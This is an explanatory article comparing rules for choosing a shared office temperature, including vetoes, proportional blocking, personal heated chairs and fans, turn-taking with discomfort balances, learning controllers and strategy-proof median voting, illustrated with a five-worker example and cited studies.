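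Both advantages depend on people reporting their limits honestly. Suppose all five workers can tolerate 3 °C either side of their preferred temperature, so the range they all accept is 23 to 25 °C. If the fifth worker claims to tolerate only 1 °C, that range shrinks to 25 °C, the warmest setting the others accept. If one of the other four makes the same claim instead, it shrinks to 23 °C. *Humans-in-the-Building* does not settle which tolerances people would choose to report, but suggests using game theory to study this.

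A veto also favours the status quo when the fallback is to change nothing. The fifth worker can block 22 °C, but if the room is already at that temperature, the veto has no effect. A rule meant to protect minorities may then mainly benefit people who already like the temperature.

One reply is to require proof of need, as disability law does. This removes the reward for claiming a narrow tolerance and keeps the strongest protection for cases of real harm. But people must then disclose their health to an employer, and those who suffer without a diagnosis don't qualify. Office workers with a "cold constitution", for example, have no disease to report. The requirement also excludes healthy people who simply want a different temperature from everyone else, though that may be acceptable for a rule about harm.

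### Sharing out the power to block

Another reply is to limit how much each person can exclude. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how a group should decide which options are acceptable before anyone chooses among them. Each person ranks the options and states which ones they accept. They adapt a voting rule by the economist Hervé Moulin that lets a group exclude a share of the options equal to its share of the people. A fifth of the people can block the fifth of the options they like least, but nobody can help to block an option they accept. Moulin showed that this is the most blocking power every group can have if some option must always survive. If each of five people could exclude a quarter of the options, together they might exclude them all.

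More precisely, a group of s people out of n can block a setting if none of them accepts it and they all prefer more than a share 1 − s/n of the options to it. Suppose the thermostat in the example office can be set anywhere from 18 to 30 °C. The fifth worker, who wants 26 °C, can block a setting alone only if they prefer more than four-fifths of that range (9.6 degrees) to it, which is true only of settings below 20.4 °C. The table shows this result and what happens if a second worker also wants 26 °C.

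| Workers who want 26 °C | They can block | The others can block | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | below 20.4 °C | below 20.5 °C and above 23.5 °C | 20.5 to 23.5 °C |
| Two of five | below 22.4 °C and above 29.6 °C | below 19.6 °C and above 24.4 °C | 22.4 to 24.4 °C |

The lone worker gets nothing from this veto, because the other four have already blocked everything below 20.5 °C. Two workers together can rule out 22 °C. A proportional veto therefore protects a sizeable minority much better than it protects one person. The veto's strength also depends on which settings are available. If the thermostat ran from 20 to 28 °C, the lone worker could block everything below 21.6 °C, even if everyone's preferences stayed the same.

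Dong and colleagues prefer a version in which a group's blocking power depends on how many people accept the option. When four accept a setting and one objects, the objector counts as one in four instead of one in five, and can block everything below 21 °C. They also add a test that compares the surviving settings in pairs and ignores anyone who accepts both. Between 21 and 23.5 °C the four are therefore not counted, and the fifth worker's preference for warmth sets the result at 23.5 °C. If all five tolerated a deviation of 2 °C from their preferred temperature, the same procedure would pick 24 °C, the one setting that everyone accepts. It therefore works as a veto rule with a built-in fallback that does not depend on the thermostat's previous setting.

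The researchers applied these rules to existing data, including 319 cases in which people had judged four AI-generated answers to an ethical question. In 50 cases, accepting every answer that at least half the people approved let through one that a minority could have blocked with less than its proportional share of power. The basic proportional veto allowed an answer that fewer than half approved in 52 cases. The preferred version avoided both problems. But the analysis assumes that people report honestly, and here too the four workers could pull the room back towards 22 °C by claiming to tolerate less than they do.

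A group could also vote on its limits and let the controller choose the daily setting within them. HSE already expects employers to consult workers about coping with high and low temperatures. If the five vote on which temperatures to allow and require 80% support, they will permit 20.5 to 23.5 °C, the range the four accept. If they require unanimity, they will permit nothing. Voting on a general rule may protect a minority better. For example, the rule could be that the office will move to the edge of the others' tolerance for anyone with a medical need. Workers who don't yet know whether they will fall ill have a reason to support this rule, and it would give the fifth worker 23.5 °C without letting one person dictate the temperature.

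## Personal devices and separate zones: removing the conflict

A room needs an aggregation rule only because everyone in it shares one temperature. Personal comfort devices, such as heated chairs, footwarmers and desk fans, remove much of the disagreement because they warm or cool only one person.

Suppose the fifth worker in the example office gets a heated chair that has the same effect as warming the room by 3 °C. The chair lowers this worker's acceptable range from 24.5–27.5 °C to 21.5–24.5 °C. The other four still accept 20.5–23.5 °C, so all five accept any setting from 21.5 to 23.5 °C.

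The chair also lowers the fifth worker's ideal room temperature from 26 to 23 °C, which brings the rules closer together:

| Rule | Without the chair | With the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total of distances | 22 °C | 22 °C |
| Smallest total of squares | 22.8 °C | 22.2 °C |
| Maximin | 24 °C | 22.5 °C |
| Veto | no permitted setting | 21.5 to 23.5 °C |

With the heated chair, the fifth worker is 1 degree from ideal at 22 °C instead of 4, and the other four are unaffected. No thermostat setting could achieve that, because without the chair the manager would have to heat the room to 25 °C to bring the fifth worker that close to ideal, 3 degrees too warm for everyone else.

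### How much difference a device makes

*A review of the corrective power of personal comfort systems* (Zhang, Arens and Zhai, 2015) compares 41 studies of such devices, most done in laboratories. It defines a device's corrective power as the difference between two room temperatures that feel the same, one with the device and one without it. If someone feels neutral at 25 °C unaided and at 22 °C in a heated chair, the chair's corrective power is 3 °C.

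| Device | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Heated chair | as much as 7 to 10 °C warmer |
| Foot, leg or wrist warmer | 2 °C warmer in a field study, 6 to 10 °C in laboratories |
| Cooled chair | 2 to 5 °C cooler |
| Air jet on the upper body, in a room at 26 or 27 °C | 1 to 3 °C cooler |
| Ceiling fan or large fan, in a room at 26 or 27 °C | about 3 °C cooler |

Heating devices have a larger effect in colder rooms, so a chair that lowers the comfortable temperature by 7 °C in a very cold room may lower it by much less at 22 °C. *Localized thermal control for global impact*, a newer analysis of 64 studies by Arachchi Appuhamilage, Rijal and Shahzad, found smaller effects, with an average shift in comfortable temperature of 2.2 °C. By their equations, a heating device lowers the comfortable temperature by about 1.9 °C when the room is at 22 °C. The fifth worker would then accept 22.6 to 25.6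 °C, and the range that suits everyone would shrink to between 22.6 and 23.5 °C. The device would still resolve the conflict, but only if the other four accepted a slightly warmer room.

These averages are rough. Arachchi Appuhamilage and colleagues converted people's votes into degrees by assuming one point on the seven-point scale equals 3 °C. They cite a range of 2 to 6 °C per point, and using 2 °C would reduce their average shift to about 1.5 °C. Only 17% of the studies took place in ordinary buildings, and half had 16 participants or fewer.

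### Chairs and votes in a county office

In 2016, a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, combined heated and cooled chairs with control based on votes through the Comfy app in a five-storey San Mateo County office building. Bauman, Raftery and colleagues (2017), in *Changing the Rules*, report that 166 of the 400 people invited to use the app did so. Far fewer people had a chair; *Occupant comfort and behavior*, the journal article on the chairs, covers 37 office workers, while McGowan (2017), in *Personal Comfort Systems Study Collects Data To Better Predict Occupant Thermal Comfort*, gives the number as 40.

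At first the app kept each zone between about 21 and 23 °C. From the end of July the researchers widened that range in steps, reaching 20.5 to 24.5 °C by the end of August. Chair users found the temperature acceptable more than 95% of the time across the whole wider range. That is far above what Huizenga and colleagues found in ordinary offices, although they did not ask about a particular moment.

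Even under the same conditions, some chair users had different preferences. Bauman and colleagues think the chairs helped most where neighbours disagreed or a space was hard to heat and cool evenly, but they call this evidence anecdotal. Across the building, votes and complaints did not change noticeably as the range widened. The chairs can explain only a little of this stability, because fewer than one in ten of the people invited to vote had one.

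The researchers could not tell whether the building saved energy, but they estimate that any saving was below 10% of the energy used for heating, cooling and ventilation. The building already had efficient controls, and the trial moved the lower limit by only about 0.5 °C and the upper limit by about 1 °C. Bauman and colleagues also suggest that the few zones using the most energy may be those whose occupants vote most. Management kept its contract for the app after the project ended, which is a good sign for the voting system but little evidence about the chairs.

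A smaller trial by the same team, at an engineering firm in San Jose, compared answers from before and after the devices arrived. The temperature was acceptable in 71% of answers before, and in an average of 82% with chairs, footwarmers and desk fans, even though the researchers had widened the permitted range to 19–26 °C. But in the warmest phase, half of the answers were beyond "slightly warm".

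Personal devices also helped many people in other field trials. In a British office, 19 of 44 people were satisfied before they tried a heated chair and 34 afterwards, according to *Analysis of the Thermal Comfort and Energy Performance of a Thermal Chair*. In the 1990s, Bauman, Carter and colleagues installed desktop units at 42 workstations in San Francisco and followed a control group without them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the only published field study in which office workers reported 100% satisfaction. However, ten of the 44 British workers were still not satisfied with the chair.

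### Choosing a seat or a small zone

A manager can also seat people where the temperature suits them. Average air temperatures in the San Mateo building differed by up to 2.9 °C from one chair to another. If the example office varied that much, the fifth worker could sit at 24.9 °C, within their tolerance range, while the others stayed at 22 °C.

*SpaceMatch* uses this natural variation by learning what each person finds comfortable and recommending a seat that matches. *Improving Occupant Thermal Comfort through Personalized Space Recommendation* reports that in a test with 12 people at Clemson University, comfort rose by at least 18.8% with no extra energy use. The method suits offices where people choose a desk each day. It is less useful to someone who has to sit with their team, or whose warm seat by the window turns cold when the sun goes in.

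Several heating and cooling units in one room can create larger differences on purpose. Laftchiev, Romeres and Nikovski (2021), in *Dynamic Thermal Comfort Optimization for Groups*, studied an open-plan office in Japan where 18 workers shared five units. The researchers, who work for Mitsubishi Electric, recorded temperatures at the desks and 136 thermostat changes over ten days. Their software worked in four steps:

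1. It assumed that each person was comfortable at every temperature recorded in the office.
2. It narrowed that range whenever the person changed a thermostat. If someone asked for warmth at 24 °C, for example, 24 °C became their lower limit.
3. It merged ranges that overlapped, which reduced 18 ranges to four.
4. It predicted how the five units would affect each desk, and searched for the settings that brought every desk closest to the middle of its occupant's range.

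Across 100 random seating plans, the predicted temperature at a desk differed from its target by an average of 0.85 °C when the software merged people's ranges and 1.09 °C when it kept them separate. Merging the ranges also moves people's targets closer together, so the smaller error is not proof that they would be more comfortable. A companion paper, *Personalizing Individual Comfort in the Group Setting* (2021), gives an average error of 0.5 °C.

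These figures come from calculations on recorded data, and the software never controlled the office. Like Thermovote, it counts people as comfortable when they give no feedback, although some workers changed a thermostat only once in ten days.

Laftchiev and colleagues attribute the larger errors to incompatible people sitting next to each other, and suggest seating people with similar preferences together. The best seating plan is hard to find because air moves between desks, so each seat's temperature depends on the settings chosen for its neighbours. *Good set points make good neighbors* (2018) addresses this problem for coworking spaces, where people with conflicting preferences rent desks in one open room.

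### Cost and energy use

Building Design+Construction's *Hyperchair gives employees access their own personal set climate controls* puts the price of one heated and cooled chair at $1,000 to $1,500. The maker says energy savings will cover the price, but the San Mateo trial gives little support for that claim in an already efficient building. Zhang and colleagues add that the tenant usually pays for the devices while the landlord gets the savings, which they consider a major reason so few are on sale.

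Giving chairs only to people who are uncomfortable at the shared setting would cost much less than giving one to everyone. The example office would need one chair instead of five. Comfy's maker favours this approach. Giving everyone a chair and letting the room temperature vary much more might save more energy, but the San Mateo researchers had too few chairs to try it.

Many workers have already solved the problem for themselves with a space heater or fan, according to *Annual Energy Savings and Thermal Comfort*, a report from NREL, a US government energy laboratory. But space heaters waste energy. Bauman and colleagues tested 12 personal heaters on a thermal manikin, a heated dummy that measures how much warmth reaches the body. Heaters that touch the body, such as heated chairs, were about 20 times as efficient as heaters that warm the air. A space heater near the thermostat could also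 make the system cool the whole zone, leaving other people colder.

### Who should have to adjust

With a heated chair, the room stays at the majority's favourite temperature and the person in the minority has to adapt. The fifth worker has to ask for the chair, keep it charged and do without it in meetings. It may also draw attention to an illness they would rather keep private. Where an office is overcooled, handing out heaters treats the people who feel cold as the problem.

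The chair helps the fifth worker more than maximin would, without making the others worse off. An employer can also pay for the chairs and offer one to anyone who wants it, so nobody has to explain why they need one.

That reply is persuasive on comfort, but the majority could use the devices instead of the minority. If the four other workers had desk fans that each offset 2 °C of warmth, they would accept 22.5 to 25.5 °C, and the room could be kept at 25 °C, which the fifth worker accepts without a device. A small fan can use as little as 1 watt. In simulations that Bauman and colleagues describe, raising the summer setpoint from 22.2 to 25 °C cut energy use for heating, cooling and ventilation by 27% on average. In summer, then, giving the fans to the majority may also be cheaper to run. The drawback is that four people have air blowing on them all day to accommodate one.

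The two sides can also share the adjustment. If the four accept 23.5 °C, the fifth worker needs only 1 °C of extra warmth to reach their tolerance range, so a weaker device would be enough. The manager should then keep the room at 23.5 °C. Lowering it to 20.5 °C to save on heating would still be acceptable to the four, but the fifth worker would be too cold even with the 3 °C chair.

### Light, noise and shared air

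Personal devices work well for temperature because a chair or a small fan affects hardly anyone else. But the San Jose firm also planned to install a large ceiling fan over its main open-plan area, and Bauman and colleagues note that it would affect several people, who might want different amounts of air. The firm would need a rule for the fan, just as it does for the thermostat.

Personal devices can resolve only some conflicts over light. A desk lamp helps someone who wants more light, but not someone who gets headaches from bright ceiling lights. That person needs less light, and tinted glasses or a screen around the desk may not be enough. Headphones have similar limits with noise. They can protect one person from a conversation, but they make it harder to hear a colleague's question and do nothing for people who want to talk without disturbing anyone.

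CIBSE Journal, a magazine for building engineers, describes how people often controlled light, air and sound themselves with windows, shades and curtains before buildings had central systems. Those controls give a person in a private room plenty of choice, but opening a window in a shared room changes the temperature, air and noise for everybody, so the group still has to decide whether it stays open.

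## Fairness over time: taking turns and compensating past discomfort

People who disagree about a window or a thermostat today will usually disagree about it again tomorrow, so a controller can let different people have their way on different days, or keep a record of who has been uncomfortable and favour them next time.

### Turns against a fixed compromise

If each worker in the example office chose the temperature for one day in five, the room would spend four days at 22 °C and one at 26 °C, which averages 22.8 °C. The table compares taking turns this way with a fixed 22.8 °C, then compares two arrangements that give the fifth worker as much influence as the other four together.

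| | Always 22.8 °C | Four days at 22 °C, one at 26 °C | Always 24 °C | Alternate days at 22 and 26 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from ideal, each of the four | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Average distance from ideal, fifth worker | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average daily total of squares | 12.8 | 25.6 | 20 | 40 |
| Comfortable days, each of the four | all | 4 in 5 | none | 1 in 2 |
| Comfortable days, fifth worker | none | 1 in 5 | none | 1 in 2 |

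If discomfort is proportional to the distance between the setting and what an occupant prefers, taking turns is no better than keeping the setting at a fixed average. If discomfort grows with the square of that distance, taking turns causes twice as much discomfort as the fixed average, because it replaces many moderate departures from occupants' preferences with fewer large ones.

The comparison changes if we count comfortable days. Everyone is comfortable within 1.5 °C of their preferred temperature, so at a fixed 22.8 °C the fifth worker is never comfortable, while taking turns gives that worker one comfortable day a week. Each of the other four loses one, and the group's total falls from 20 comfortable person-days a week to 17. The case for taking turns is stronger when the alternative is a fixed 24 °C, at which nobody is ever comfortable, because alternating between 22 and 26 °C makes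 everyone comfortable half the time.

So the choice depends on how people experience a run of days. If being 3.2 degrees too cold is nearly as bad as being 4 degrees too cold, the fifth worker gives up little to get a comfortable Friday. A steady compromise is kinder if discomfort rises sharply between 3.2 and 4 degrees.

### Keeping a balance for each person

A calendar of turns ignores who is in the room and how uncomfortable each choice makes them. To address this, *Exploring fairness in participatory thermal comfort control in smart buildings* (Shin, Yus and colleagues, 2017) takes a method for dividing the driving in a carpool and uses it to divide discomfort in a shared room. When four people share a ride, each owes a quarter of the driving, and the group can keep track of who has driven less than their share.

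Shin (2019) gives the details in a doctoral dissertation, *Addressing Privacy, Fairness, and Scalability Challenges for Context-Aware Applications in Smart Environments*. The method works in rounds, such as successive meetings in the same room:

1. Everyone present votes on the seven-point scale from −3 to +3, and the controller considers each of the seven values as the group's result.
2. A person's loss is the gap between their vote and the group's result.
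3. The controller adds up the losses and divides by the number of people present. This is the loss each person would bear if they shared it equally.
4. It subtracts that equal share from each person's actual loss and adds the difference to the person's running balance. A positive balance means that the person has borne more than their share so far.

Shin calls a rule fair if everyone's balance stays within some fixed limit, however many rounds pass. The usual rules fail this test. Suppose five people always vote −3 and one always votes +3. Majority and median both choose −3, so the lone voter loses 6 points and the others lose nothing. An equal share of that loss would be 1 point each, so the lone voter's balance rises by 5 every round and reaches 500 after 100 rounds. The mean chooses −2, but the balance still rises by 3.3 a round.

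In the worked example in Shin's dissertation, the controller picks the value that keeps the largest balance, positive or negative, as small as possible. That value is 0, where all six people lose 3 points and no balance changes. But the fairness proof applies to a different rule, under which the person with the highest balance gets their way. Shin argues that under this rule no balance can exceed seven times the number of participants. For five people the limit is 35 points, or several rounds of the worst possible loss, so someone could still have a bad week or two but couldn't keep losing indefinitely. Shin also says that a variant based on the largest balance can fail in unusual cases, so the guarantee probably doesn't cover the rule in the worked example.

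If the controller in the example office measured losses in degrees, the rule that keeps the largest balance small would hold the room at 24 °C every day, as maximin does. The rule that serves whoever has the highest balance would alternate between 22 and 26 °C. A day at 22 °C adds 3.2 to the fifth worker's balance and subtracts 0.8 from each of the others', and a day at 26 °C reverses this.

Neither rule gives a larger group more influence. If 99 people wanted 22 °C and one wanted 26 °C, the room would still spend half its days at 26 °C. By the same accounting, giving each of the five workers one day a week is unfair, because the fifth worker's balance grows by 9.6 a week, just as it would at a fixed 22.8 °C. That result will seem odd to someone who thinks each worker should get an equal number of choices. Shin's definition requires equal discomfort, which is much more demanding than equal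 turns when one person disagrees with everyone else.

### Simulated meetings and a simulated building

Shin first simulated a weekly meeting of ten people, at least four of whom voted each time. In one version nine people preferred it cool and one preferred it warm, and in another the group split evenly. Balances kept growing under majority, mean, trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the most extreme votes) and median, but stayed within limits under the new method. But with the nine-to-one split, the new method made the group much less comfortable overall, because nearly everyone else was uncomfortable each time the one person who preferred it warm got their way.

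The second simulation used real movements, taken from five days of Wi-Fi records for 1,065 devices in a six-storey university building. Shin treated each device as a person and assigned the temperature preferences artificially. The table shows the highest balance anyone had at the end.

| Rule | 90% prefer cool, 10% warm | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Median | 7.5 | 6 |
| Mean | 7.5 | 2.83 |
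| Trimmed mean | 2.5 | 2.83 |
| Shin's method | 3 | 3 |
| Variant based on the largest balance | 0.5 | 0.83 |

Shin's method was no better here than the trimmed mean, perhaps because five days is too short for a lasting grievance to build up. Most zones also held only a few people at a time. The variant without a guarantee produced the most equal result, but its average discomfort was much higher than under the other rules, although Shin describes it as similar. With the even split, average discomfort was 0.2 under majority rule, 0.25 under Shin's method and 0.48 under the variant. With the 90/10 split, it was 0.06, 0.11 and 0.8.

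### Controllers that learn to be fair

Three later systems, all from the University of California, Irvine, build a running measure of fairness into the controller. Two of them use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each and gradually favours the actions that lead to higher rewards.

*FaiR-IoT* (Elmalaki, 2021) tracks how much influence each person has had. The controller gives every occupant a weight and sets the thermostat to the weighted average of the temperatures they want. It then compares the average weight each person has received, counting recent weights more heavily. Half of the controller's reward depends on the occupants' comfort and half on how evenly it has distributed the weights.

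Elmalaki tested it on a simulated house with three occupants. When the reward counted only comfort, the controller gave all the weight to the person who spent the most time at home, because that person's comfort added the most to the reward. With the fairness term, it shifted priority among the three, and the spread of their weights fell about thirtyfold. Elmalaki notes that the COVID-19 pandemic prevented experiments with people at the time.

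However, equal weights do not produce equal comfort. If all five workers in the example office had a weight of 0.2, the thermostat would stay at 22.8 °C. The arrangement would be perfectly fair by this measure, even though the fifth worker would be 3.2 degrees too cold every day.

*FAIRO* (Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki, 2023) comes closer to what people experience. Its controller records how often each person has been satisfied and how often not, counting them as satisfied when the setting was within 2.5 degrees of what they wanted. It finds the person whose record differs most from the others', for better or worse, and learns to raise or lower that person's weight. Half the reward is for making the records more alike and half is for comfort.

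The test ran for 62.5 days in another simulated house, with three people whose wishes changed as they slept, relaxed, worked or did housework. The table gives each person's satisfaction score after the controller had finished learning. The score is roughly the share of recent time that the person was satisfied.

| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three wishes | 45% | 51% | 49% |
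| FAIRO | 64% | 65% | 64% |
| Taking turns | 75% | 79% | 70% |

FAIRO treated the three people in the house most equally, as its designers intended. But when they took turns, even the least satisfied person was satisfied more often than the most satisfied person was under FAIRO. All three therefore seem to have little reason to prefer FAIRO.

The result for turns probably overstates how well they work, though. The simulated thermostat switched to the next person's preferred temperature every six minutes, and the satisfaction count compared preferences with the thermostat setting, which can change instantly, rather than with the slower-changing air temperature. In Shin's simulator, a room takes between 30 and 60 minutes to change by 1 °C. It would change by at most 0.2 °C in six minutes, so rapid turns in a real house would feel much like a constant average. Turns that last a day avoid this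 problem.

*FinA* (Zhao and Elmalaki, 2023) tracks the size of each person's discomfort as well as how often it occurs. Its controller records the gap between each person's preferred setting and the actual one over the last 100 six-minute steps, or ten hours, and gives recent gaps more weight. At each step it solves an optimisation problem, without learning. The second of the paper's five versions applies the maximin rule to past and upcoming discomfort. It adds each person's record to the gap they would have at the next setting, then chooses the setting that makes the largest of these sums as small as possible.

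Suppose the example office has been at 22 °C for ten hours. The fifth worker's record is then about 2 and everyone else's is zero. The controller would choose 25 °C, where the fifth worker's sum is 2 + 1 = 3 and everyone else's is 0 + 3 = 3. As the records evened out, the temperature would drift back to 24 °C.

In a simulation of about 12 days, this version made people's satisfaction rates far more alike than averaging or taking turns did. Taking turns again satisfied people most often overall, but in a notable number of steps it left the temperature more than 10 °F (5.6 °C) from someone's preference. Zhao and Elmalaki report that their versions improved fairness by 66.7% on average over *FaiR-IoT*. That figure appears to compare the spread of discomfort in one system with the spread of weights in the other, so it is weak evidence of which would treat people better. The ten-hour memory is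 also a limitation in an office, because a worker who was cold all last month would start today with almost the same record as one who was cold only yesterday.

### No field test so far

All the results for Shin's method and the three Irvine systems come from simulated occupants. *Diversity and Sustainability Trade-offs in Group Thermal Comfort Provision* (Ma, 2023), from the French engineering school Telecom SudParis, also uses simulated occupants, and compares five strategies for a building in five cities. The first strategy followed the majority, the second let the setpoint drift towards the outdoor temperature to save energy, and the third favoured people who had lost out before. The fourth combined these three, and the fifth always used 23 °C.

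The majority strategy did best on comfort, the fairness and hybrid strategies on equality, and the drift and hybrid strategies on energy. The hybrid generally had the best average score, but that average weights the three goals equally, which is a value judgment. The equality ranking is unsurprising because the fairness strategy was built to respond to past loss and, according to Ma's slides, equality was measured by the spread of people's accumulated extra losses.

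A newer simulation, *Sustainable Heating with Karma* (2026), models flats that share a limited supply of heat at the KTH Live-In Lab, a test building in Stockholm. When the heat was divided in proportion to demand, one household that kept opening its windows made every flat less comfortable. When it was divided using credits, called karma, most of the discomfort fell on that household. This works because each flat has its own temperature. In a single room, credits couldn't confine the cold to the person who opened the window.

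Trials with people have tested only rules that ignore past discomfort. Kim and colleagues tested three methods of combining predictions of occupants' comfort in a Seoul apartment. They collected 697 votes after the controller had acted, and none of the methods averaged more than 70% comfort. The method that gave extra weight to very uncomfortable people helped them but had inconsistent results for the group. It is unknown whether those people would have accepted a worse day in return for a better one later, because nobody seems to have run a field trial of turn-taking or discomfort credits in a shared room. The nearest evidence is the restaurant study by Waterschoot and colleagues, in which outsiders rated taking turns as slightly fairer than the other rules.

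### Absences, false claims and unbearable days

Turns fixed by the calendar work badly when people come and go. If Friday is the 26 °C day and the fifth worker stays at home on Fridays, four people are too warm for nobody's benefit. A balance that counts only the people present avoids this, but it is then unclear who should compensate whom when someone changes rooms. Suppose the fifth worker is uncomfortable for months and then moves to another room. If the balance moves too, the new colleagues must give up comfort to make up for what the old ones enjoyed. If it returns to zero, the old colleagues never compensate the worker. Resetting balances is probably better where people change rooms often, and carrying them over makes more sense in a team that sits together for years.

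Giving people credit for past discomfort also gives them a reason to report discomfort they don't feel, because a false vote that adds to their balance can affect next week's temperature as well as today's. Instead of counting complaints, a controller could reduce this incentive by calculating discomfort from the gap between the measured temperature and each person's stated ideal, which they could change only occasionally. People who have given up voting would also benefit, because they would still earn credit. However, this wouldn't stop someone from stating a false ideal.

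The most serious objection to taking turns is that a good day may not make up for a terrible one. At 26 °C the four workers are 4 degrees too warm, and if the heat makes one of them ill, four pleasant days at 22 °C do not make up for that. Turn-taking therefore needs limits that nobody's turn can override.

Taking turns can also involve much smaller temperature changes than switching between the two ideals. In the example office, four days at 23.5 °C and one at 24.5 °C would give everyone as many comfortable days as four at 22 °C and one at 26 °C, because the milder settings are at the edges of the two tolerance ranges. Nobody would ever be more than 2.5 degrees from their ideal, and the average daily total of squared deviations would fall from 25.6 to about 17.7. The drawback is that the four would spend most days at the warm edge of what they accept.

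## Exaggerated votes and how rules can discourage them

A worker can often bring the room closer to the temperature they want by reporting a false ideal. Suppose the controller in the example office lets everyone report an ideal from 18 to 30 °C. The fifth worker wants 26 °C but reports 30 °C. If the controller uses the mean, the room warms from 22.8 to 23.6 °C. If it uses the midpoint between the lowest and highest reports, which is the maximin setting when everyone is equally sensitive, the room warms from 24 to 26 °C and the fifth worker gets exactly what they want. If it uses the median, the room stays at 22 °C.

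The other four can exaggerate too. Under the mean, they can bring the room back to 22 °C by reporting 20 °C each, or two of them can report 18 °C while the other two report honestly. The manager then learns very little from the reports. If the other four report 20 °C, the fifth worker would report 30 °C whether their true ideal was 23 or 29 °C.

Under the midpoint rule, only one of the four has to report 18 °C to bring the room back to 24 °C. Neither side can push any further, so as long as somebody wants the room cooler than 24 °C and somebody wants it warmer, it stays there regardless of their exact ideals.

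| | Mean | Midpoint | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 22.8 °C | 24 °C | 22 °C |
| The fifth worker reports 30 °C | 23.6 °C | 26 °C | 22 °C |
| The other four respond | 22 °C | 24 °C | 22 °C |

The midpoint rule reaches the true maximin setting only because 24 °C happens to be the middle of the permitted scale. If the controller accepted reports from 18 to 28 °C, the same contest would end at 23 °C, so whoever chose the scale would in effect have chosen the temperature.

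### What averaging becomes when everyone exaggerates

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, worked out the result of such a contest when a group uses the mean and everyone knows what the others want. Almost everyone votes at one end of the scale or the other. If all votes count equally, the result is the median of a list that combines people's true ideals with the points that divide the scale into as many equal parts as there are people. For five people and a scale from 18 to 30 °C, those points are 20.4, 22.8, 25.2 and 27.6 °C. If four people's ideal is 22 °C and the fifth's is 26 °C, the list has nine numbers and its median is 22 °C.

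So the lone worker loses the small benefit that an honest average would have given them, but a larger minority keeps some of it. If two of the five want 26 °C, they report 30 °C, the other three report 18 °C, and the mean is 22.8 °C. An honest average would be 23.6 °C, and a majority vote would give 22 °C. Renault and Trannoy show that averaging is sure to help a minority when its share of the votes is larger than the distance between the majority's choice and the end of the scale farthest from what the minority wants, measured as a share of the scale. Here that distance, from 22 °C to 18 °C, is a third of the scale. Two workers have 40% of the votes, which is enough, while one worker has only 20%.

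A manager can also protect the minority by limiting the temperatures that workers may report. If nobody may report less than 21 °C, the best the four can do is report 21 °C each, and the fifth worker's 30 °C brings the mean to 22.8 °C. To get the same result from the median, the manager would have to forbid any report below 22.8 °C. Renault and Trannoy found more generally that averaging needs a milder restriction than majority voting does. But the manager has to know whether the minority wants the room warmer or cooler before setting the limit.

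### Why the median resists exaggeration

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting a preference. The median has this property when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one ideal and never likes a setting better for being further from it on the same side. For the five workers, the proof takes four steps:

1. The controller sorts the five reports and chooses the third. Call this setting m.
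2. A worker whose ideal is m already has the best possible result.
3. Suppose a worker's ideal is warmer than m. Any report above m leaves the third place unchanged, so exaggerating achieves nothing. A report below m either leaves the setting where it is or makes the room cooler, which takes it further from that worker's ideal.
4. The same argument works in reverse for a worker whose ideal is cooler than m.

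These steps hold even if the other workers are dishonest, so a worker doesn't have to guess how colleagues will vote. Under the mean, however, a worker's best vote depends on everyone else's.

Groups cannot gain by lying together either. To warm the example office, the fifth worker would have to persuade two of the other four to report a preference above 22 °C, which would leave those two in a room they like less. They might agree if the fifth worker offered something in return, such as covering their late shifts.

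The proof depends on the shape of people's preferences. *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability* (Arribillaga and Massó, 2014) gives room temperature as a natural case of single-peaked preferences, alongside tax rates and the location of a public building. But someone who wants 22 °C might prefer 29 °C to 26 °C if the manager sends everyone home when it gets that hot. If preferences can take any shape, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, and with three or more possible outcomes the only strategy-proof rule is to let one person decide everything.

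### Moulin's fixed ballots

In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), Moulin showed that the median belongs to a larger family of strategy-proof rules. He considered rules under which people with single-peaked preferences report only their ideal setting. The rules had to treat everyone alike and be efficient, which means never choosing a setting when another would suit somebody better and nobody worse. Every strategy-proof rule of this kind takes the median of people's reports and some fixed ballots, which are extra votes that the designer casts in advance. There are always fewer fixed ballots than people.

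Five workers and four fixed ballots make nine votes, so the fifth in order decides. The designer's choice of ballots matters a great deal:

| Fixed ballots | One of five wants 26 °C | Two of five want 26 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Two at 18 °C, two at 30 °C | 22 °C | 22 °C |
| 20.4, 22.8, 25.2 and 27.6 °C | 22 °C | 22.8 °C |
| All four at 24 °C | 24 °C | 24 °C |
| All four at 30 °C | 26 °C | 26 °C |

With two fixed votes at each end of the range, the fixed votes cancel out and the result is the ordinary median of the occupants' votes. With all four at 24 °C, the room stays at 24 °C unless everyone wants it warmer or everyone wants it cooler. With all four at 30 °C, the controller always follows whoever wants the warmest room.

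The evenly spaced ballots are the same points that Renault and Trannoy's analysis produced, so this rule gives honest people the result that averaging gives people who exaggerate as much as they can. In *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) call it the uniform median and prove that it is the only strategy-proof rule that is also proportional, so if three people want one end of the scale and two want the other, the setting is two-fifths of the way from the first end to the second. If every ideal on the scale is equally likely, it also produces the smallest expected total of squared distances of any strategy-proof rule. A manager who likes the mean but worries about exaggeration could reasonably use this rule instead.

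A designer can therefore protect a lone worker without giving anyone a reason to lie, by putting all the ballots at 24 °C. But the designer has to choose 24 °C without knowing who will be in the room. If the four wanted 20 °C and the fifth wanted 25 °C, the rule would still give 24 °C.

Fixed ballots also help when some preferences are not single-peaked. Arribillaga and Massó compare these rules by the range of preferences that would let someone manipulate them. The ordinary median is among the most vulnerable in the family by that test, and the rule with every fixed ballot at 24 °C is less vulnerable. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) examines how many people would have to act together to manipulate a median rule in an obvious way.

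### A median vote for buildings

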